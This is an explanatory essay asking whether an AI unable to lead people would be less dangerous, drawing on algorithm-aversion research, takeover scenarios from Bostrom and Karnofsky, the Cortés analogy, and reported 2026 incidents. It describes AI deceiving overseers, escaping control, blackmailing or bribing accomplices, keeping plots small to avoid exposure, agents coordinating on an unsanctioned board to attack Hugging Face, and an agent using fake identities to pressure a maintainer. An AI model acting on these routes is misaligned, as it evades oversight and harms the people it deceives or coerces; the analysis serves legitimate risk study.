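People who know that advice comes from a machine sometimes prefer it and sometimes reject it. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked people to estimate things like a stranger's weight from a photograph, then gave them advice. Participants moved their estimates further towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people. Experts in forecasting were an exception. They gave the algorithm less weight than laypeople did, and their accuracy suffered.

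Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found nearly the opposite in *Algorithm Aversion*, where participants bet on the forecasts of either an algorithm or a human. Participants who had watched the algorithm forecast and make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it do better than the human. They forgave similar mistakes more easily in a person.

The two findings are compatible because the people who preferred the algorithm's advice had mostly not seen it fail, while those who avoided it had. This suggests that people might trust an AI a good deal at first but lose that trust faster than they would in a human leader. A superintelligence would also make visible mistakes, though presumably fewer, since no forecaster can be right about everything people or rivers do. If the cellars flooded once after it had said they wouldn't, people might give its excellent record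 less weight than it deserves.

Whether people know they are dealing with a machine may matter less than what they think the machine is. The persuasion experiments alone can't show whether knowing matters, because nobody told people whether their partner was human. But Hackenburg and colleagues report that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive. According to Fortune (2026), a Boston Consulting Group study found that workers are more likely to blame an AI for mistakes when their company presents it as an "employee".

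People also become more willing to use an algorithm if they have some control over it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst and colleagues let some participants adjust an algorithm's forecasts of students' test scores before using them. These participants were much more likely to choose the algorithm than those who had to accept its forecasts unchanged. How much they could adjust the forecasts hardly mattered, and being allowed to make even small changes left them more satisfied with the process.

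A right of appeal gives people control after a decision instead of before it. The European Union's 2024 directive on platform work entitles workers to an explanation and a human review of important automated decisions, and requires a human to decide whether to close someone's account. Andon Labs similarly reviewed Luna's recommendation to dismiss an employee before any dismissal. The employee could complain to a person, which may be part of why people agreed to work there.

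An AI that wanted residents to dig a ditch could use the same approach by letting them choose which Saturday to work, swap stretches and object to any job they thought unfair. This would probably make them more willing, and it might improve the plan, since residents know local details such as which garden has a dog. But if token control makes people as willing as real control does, their willingness is a poor guide to how much control they have.

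## If an AI could not lead people, would it be less dangerous?

An AI that could not lead people would probably be somewhat less dangerous, at least while it needed many people to knowingly work for it. But most accounts of how an AI could take power depend much less on leadership than on money, deception, threats and other AI systems.

### Does power depend on leading people?

In his essay of May 2026, Patel argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together, and much less from clever scheming. Donald Trump, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate, and that government gives him authority. Physicists don't run the world, and Patel suspects that extreme power is even less correlated with abstract reasoning than with height. He thinks games like Go and Diplomacy mislead us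 because they isolate strategic reasoning and reward it. (Diplomacy is an odd example, since players can hardly win it without talking others into alliances.)

Patel also distinguishes what intelligence does for a person from what it does for a society. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but Britain had many people like him, and they helped it build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary business, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone.

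If Patel is right about power and the intelligence-gap argument is right about leadership, a superintelligence might end up like Trevithick, brilliant but without influence. A reader of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum gave two reasons to doubt this. First, an AI trained on the right data could combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people, which the physicist may lack. Second, thousands of nearly identical copies of an AI could work together towards the same goal.

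Chess programs have learned to allow for partners far weaker than themselves, so it is hard to deny, as someone who accepts the intelligence-gap argument would, that training could give a superintelligence a feel for people. The point about copies is a stronger objection still, because copies are equally intelligent and the argument doesn't apply to them. Patel's view of power remains mostly intact, but the collaborators are now copies of the AI. An AI with a million capable copies has a large organisation before it has won over a single person, though at first the copies could do only what a computer can do.

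An AI could also speak to everyone individually. A candidate who could only give speeches would need some other enormous advantage to beat one who could have a long conversation with every voter. Current AI systems change more minds in such conversations than trained debaters do, although most of the effect fades. But talking to every voter doesn't guarantee their trust, especially if they suspect the candidate of telling each of them something different.

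### Hawking's cat

In *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk published on Idle Words, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski asks how Stephen Hawking would get his cat into a carrier. However much Hawking learned about cats, he couldn't talk an unwilling one into going in. Cegłowski chose Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, because an AI on a server, having no body, would also have to talk people into things. He adds that Einstein could grab his cat but would have to use brute force, and the cat might do well in the fight. He also mentions the Australian soldiers who used machine guns against emus in the 1930s and lost because the emus scattered.

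The example shows that understanding a creature is not enough to control it. Cegłowski also doubts that a superintelligence would understand us well, since we can't "think like a cat" either. The chess programs are some evidence against that doubt, but not against his main point, because their partners couldn't refuse to play.

*AGI Analogies* (2018) replies with a different story about cats. Two cats agree to sit still whatever happens. A person with a laser pointer can make them break the agreement at once, and the cats won't recognise this as an attack. No cat would think of inventing a laser. A vastly more intelligent AI might likewise control people by a means that no person would think of.

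An AI that steered people the way a laser pointer steers a cat would not be leading them, since the cat shares no goal with the person holding the pointer. Such an AI could still be dangerous, because it wouldn't need to lead people to control them. But nobody has shown that people have a reflex as easy to exploit as the cat's. The essay suggests that a long sequence of vowels might make the listener set the AI free. It also says that we can't, by definition, imagine the real method, which makes the claim very hard to test.

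Hawking could get his cat into the carrier by asking someone else to do it. He would need only one willing person, and would hardly need the cat's cooperation. Similarly, an AI that couldn't win over a whole population might need only a few people to help it deal with the rest, and it might recruit them by paying them.

### Where would an AI need people?

*Superintelligence 8* summarises a takeover scenario from Bostrom's 2014 book. Researchers build an AI that gets better at improving itself, until it does most of the work of improvement and perhaps gains other extraordinary abilities. It then secretly makes a long-term plan, pretends to be nice and escapes human control if it needs to. Finally, it acts openly. In one version, which Idle Words quotes, tiny hidden factories worldwide suddenly produce nerve gas or mosquito-sized missiles.

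People's cooperation matters most at the start of this scenario, when the researchers are working for their own reasons and the AI doesn't have to recruit them. The AI's pretending to be nice is deception rather than leadership. By the time the missiles appear, people's willingness to cooperate makes no difference. Bostrom lists manipulating people among the AI's possible "superpowers", but he also lists hacking, making money and developing weapons, so an AI that was bad with people might use one of those instead.

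Holden Karnofsky describes a scenario that involves people more in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022). He supposes that AI systems are only about as capable as humans but very numerous. Using estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he calculates that the computing power needed to train the first such system could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equivalent to roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The intelligence-gap argument doesn't apply to these systems, because they are no more intelligent than we are.

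The AIs' main problem is that people can switch off the servers. Karnofsky thinks they would need a headquarters where they could safely run computers and build equipment. Human allies could rent it for them, and the authorities might not notice because it would officially belong to humans. He suggests the AIs could recruit these allies through manipulation, deception, blackmail or a sincere promise to treat them better once AIs are in charge. Only the promise resembles leadership, and it is closer to a bribe unless the ally comes to want what the AIs want.

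AIs might also not need allies at first. They could stay on a company's servers and appear to be earning it money while they worked on their own plans. Or they could threaten a chief executive or political leader, or make a deal with a government.

*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* tentatively objects that Karnofsky leaves out the likely geopolitical context and the messiness of the real world. Rival governments would probably look into anyone who was secretly filling warehouses with servers, so recruiting people in secret would be harder than it sounds.

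The table lists the main things an AI might need from people and what leadership would add to the other ways of getting them.

| What the AI needs | Ways to get it without leading | What leadership would add |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers to build and improve it | Their employer already pays them | Very little |
| Property and servers | Payment, deception, a human owner on paper | Owners who stay loyal after learning the truth |
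| Protection from being switched off | Hiding, threats, being too profitable to stop | People who defend it openly |
| Physical work | Wages, and later robots | Care and initiative |
| Support from a government or army | Threats, deals, an official who takes its advice | Obedience to dangerous or unpopular orders |
| Control of a population | Force, if it has enough machines | Much less need for force |

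Money and threats work best when few people need to know what is going on. Suppose n people know about an AI's plan, and each has an independent chance q of reporting it within a year. The chance that nobody does is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

If an AI has bribed its accomplices and each has an independent 5% chance of revealing the secret, the probability that all of them keep it is 60% for ten people but only 0.6% for a hundred. If the hundred believe in the plan and each person's chance of revealing it falls to 1%, the probability rises to 37%. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that being unable to lead would be a serious handicap for a plan that needed a hundred accomplices and a much smaller one for a plan that needed ten.

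An AI would therefore want to keep the number of accomplices low. The builders of a data centre don't need to know who will use it, so a front person can hire them as any other client would.

A superintelligence that no one could understand could also use a less advanced AI as a go-between. The simpler system would turn the plan into instructions people could follow, and would be close enough to them in ability to notice when they were confused. A commenter on the essay *The Problem* argues that if AI systems about as good as humans exist for several years before wildly superhuman ones, the superhuman ones will arrive in a very different world. Suitable go-betweens would be common by then. But people would be using those systems too, including to check on stronger ones, so a superintelligence could not count on the systems' help.

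### Directing human hands

An AI would need the most people if it wanted to build factories and power stations before robots could do the work. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect rapid industrial growth to happen in three stages: AI systems first direct human workers, then robots replace the workers, and eventually extremely small machines do the building.

During the first stage, workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones. The AI would watch what each person did and give advice in real time. It would also redesign the work of whole factories and adjust the plans for large projects as it tracked everyone on them. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that workers could become about twice as productive and that better organisation could multiply output by another three. A further doubling would come from people moving into manual work because nobody needed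 them at a desk any more. Together that gives

2 × 3 × 2 = 12,

which they round to about 10. They describe the whole analysis as rough.

Nearly all of this is management. A worker told to "tighten the bolt on your left" doesn't need to understand the factory or share the AI's reasons for building it. Moving a compost heap three metres to the left made no sense to the man at number 12, but even that instruction would be easy to follow for £20 an hour.

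But some of the difference between an average worker and an excellent one is probably effort and care, which wages don't reliably buy. Uber and Lyft drivers found ways around instructions they disliked, and factory workers could too. If an AI couldn't make individual workers any more productive, but the other estimates held, output would rise by a factor of 3 × 2 = 6 instead of 12. In this example, an AI that could manage people but not lead them would produce half as much, but it would still have a huge economy.

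Workers could also refuse as a group. A strike would be a much bigger problem for an AI than one uncooperative employee, and leadership would help it avoid one. Davidson and Hadshar note that the speed of this stage will depend on regulation and on how well people adapt, and that higher productivity might mean that people lose some of their freedom. In a later Forethought conversation, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill keep the same first stage and discuss why authoritarian regimes might have an advantage in such growth. One possible reason is that they can order people to work and ban strikes.

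An AI may not need human hands for long. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 5* argues that an AI able to do any remote job could probably operate robots too, once someone had built them. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that the number of robots might at first double in about a year, and they expect later doublings to be faster. Even at the initial rate, an AI that started with 1% of the robots it needed would get the rest in six to seven doublings, or about six or seven years.

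In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra describes the end of this process as "self-sufficient AI". Such systems would have their own mines, factories and robots, and could keep maintaining themselves and growing in number even if a plague killed every human. Once AI is self-sufficient, its inability to lead people would not protect us. Until then, an AI that drove its workers away would risk breaking down with nobody to repair it.

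### Cortés and his allies

Small groups of outsiders have taken over empires with the help of people who lived there. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo uses three such cases to argue that a small AI could take over the world without an overwhelming advantage in technology.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. The Aztec empire had several million people, but many of its subjects resented it, and some joined him. For his final assault on the capital in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He promised the emperor that he came in peace, took him hostage and gave orders through him. The Spanish later ruled through other local figures, chiefly Manco Inca.

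The conquistadors used most of the methods in the table above. Pizarro's promise was deception, and taking hostages was coercion. Cortés did lead his allies to some extent, since they wanted to defeat the Aztecs as much as he did. But they didn't know what he would do next. After the victory, the Spanish broke their treaties and took control of the allies as well.

Kokotajlo thinks local rulers often misjudged the Spanish, who had more experience of this kind of conquest. If so, people can be in danger from a leader they don't fully understand. Cortés's allies fought for him without understanding enough of his plan to see that they should have stopped him.

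Critics object that disease explains the conquests better than cunning does. Smallpox killed a huge share of the local population, and in Peru it had killed an emperor and helped start a civil war before Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox also struck Cortés's allies and that disease helped the Spanish mainly by causing chaos. Disease also played no part in the success of Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand men and again with local allies. A critic might answer that capturing ports is much easier than conquering an empire.

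The critics are probably right that these cases don't show what a small force can do in normal times. A society that has lost most of its people and many of its leaders may be much weaker than you would expect from the number of survivors. But even with the help of smallpox, Cortés did not take the capital without his allies.

A more basic limit of the comparison is that the Spanish were no more intelligent than the people they conquered, so it can't show whether a superintelligence could win allies across a large gap in intelligence. It does suggest that an outsider can use the authority of local leaders instead of earning its own. Kokotajlo imagines a war between people with AI advisers and people without them, in which the side with advisers wins and the advisers become the real rulers.

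Patel's point about authority would help an AI that advised a president. If the president followed its advice, the president's orders would carry the authority of the office, and soldiers and civil servants would obey them as they always had. Only the president would need to trust the AI or understand what it said.

Ruling through someone else is risky, though. The people of the Aztec capital began to rebel while Cortés held their emperor captive, and Manco Inca escaped the Spanish and destroyed four columns of their reinforcements. A president could also change his mind or lose an election.

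### Followers that aren't human

An incident in July 2026 gives some evidence of how AI agents get help now. Agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research institute METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board and that roughly 700 took part in the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) adds that the agents formed a hierarchy in which one assigned jobs to the others.

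These agents organised hundreds of collaborators without any human followers, which supports the view that copies of an AI can replace people in some kinds of work. But the attack took place entirely on computers, which depend on people for power and repairs. The details are also uncertain, because the outside investigators examined only a small part of the evidence and used AI tools that sometimes made mistakes.

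In the other incident, the agent did need a person's cooperation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing agents' hacking skills when one of them tried to get harmful code into a public software project. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how the agent used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards, and it isn't certain how far the agent believed it was dealing with real people. AISI found unsanctioned actions in only 10 of 122 runs and no evidence of real-world harm. We can't infer much from one refusal about how often such pressure would work, and AISI warns that in several cases the attempts came close to succeeding. But the refusal is a good example of how a person can still block an AI that needs their agreement. The maintainer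 understood the request well enough to turn it down, so the agent didn't fail because it was too intelligent for humans to understand.

### Power with people's consent

An AI that led very well could gain power because people wanted it to, so it may be a mistake to worry mainly about an AI that can't lead and has to trick people.

*AGI Analogies* points out that people feed, house and protect cows because they want to eat them, not because cows have persuaded them to. People might similarly hand work over to an AI just because it does the work well. The comparison is imperfect because cows have gained no power over farmers, whereas an AI that ran a country's electricity and wrote its ministers' briefings would have a great deal of power.

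In Cold Takes, Karnofsky similarly expects people to do most of the work of spreading AI systems through the economy, because it will be profitable. The short story *A Friendly Face (Another Failure Story)* also begins with a commercial product, a "perfect virtual assistant", and has a later chapter called "Takeover from within".

This route to power would be hard to notice, because it wouldn't require fake identities or blackmail. Suppose an AI organises the ditch-clearing so well that the residents ask it to run the drainage budget. The cellars stay dry, so the council puts it in charge of the roads, and then the schools. Each of these decisions is sensible and fairly voted on. After twenty years, nobody on the council remembers how to do any of these jobs, and the residents can no longer dismiss the AI without seriously harming themselves.

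They might also not know what they had agreed to. People who can't understand an AI's reasoning can still vote for its plans, just as Cortés's allies fought for his. According to the intelligence-gap argument, poor understanding stops people from following an AI. If they follow it anyway, because they like it and it has a good record, their poor understanding makes their consent a much weaker protection.

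None of this makes it wrong to follow a good leader, human or AI. The most important question is whether people can still change their minds. The residents could partly test this early by taking back control of the ditch for a year and seeing whether the AI let them. But an AI that was waiting to control the whole council would probably give up a ditch without complaint.
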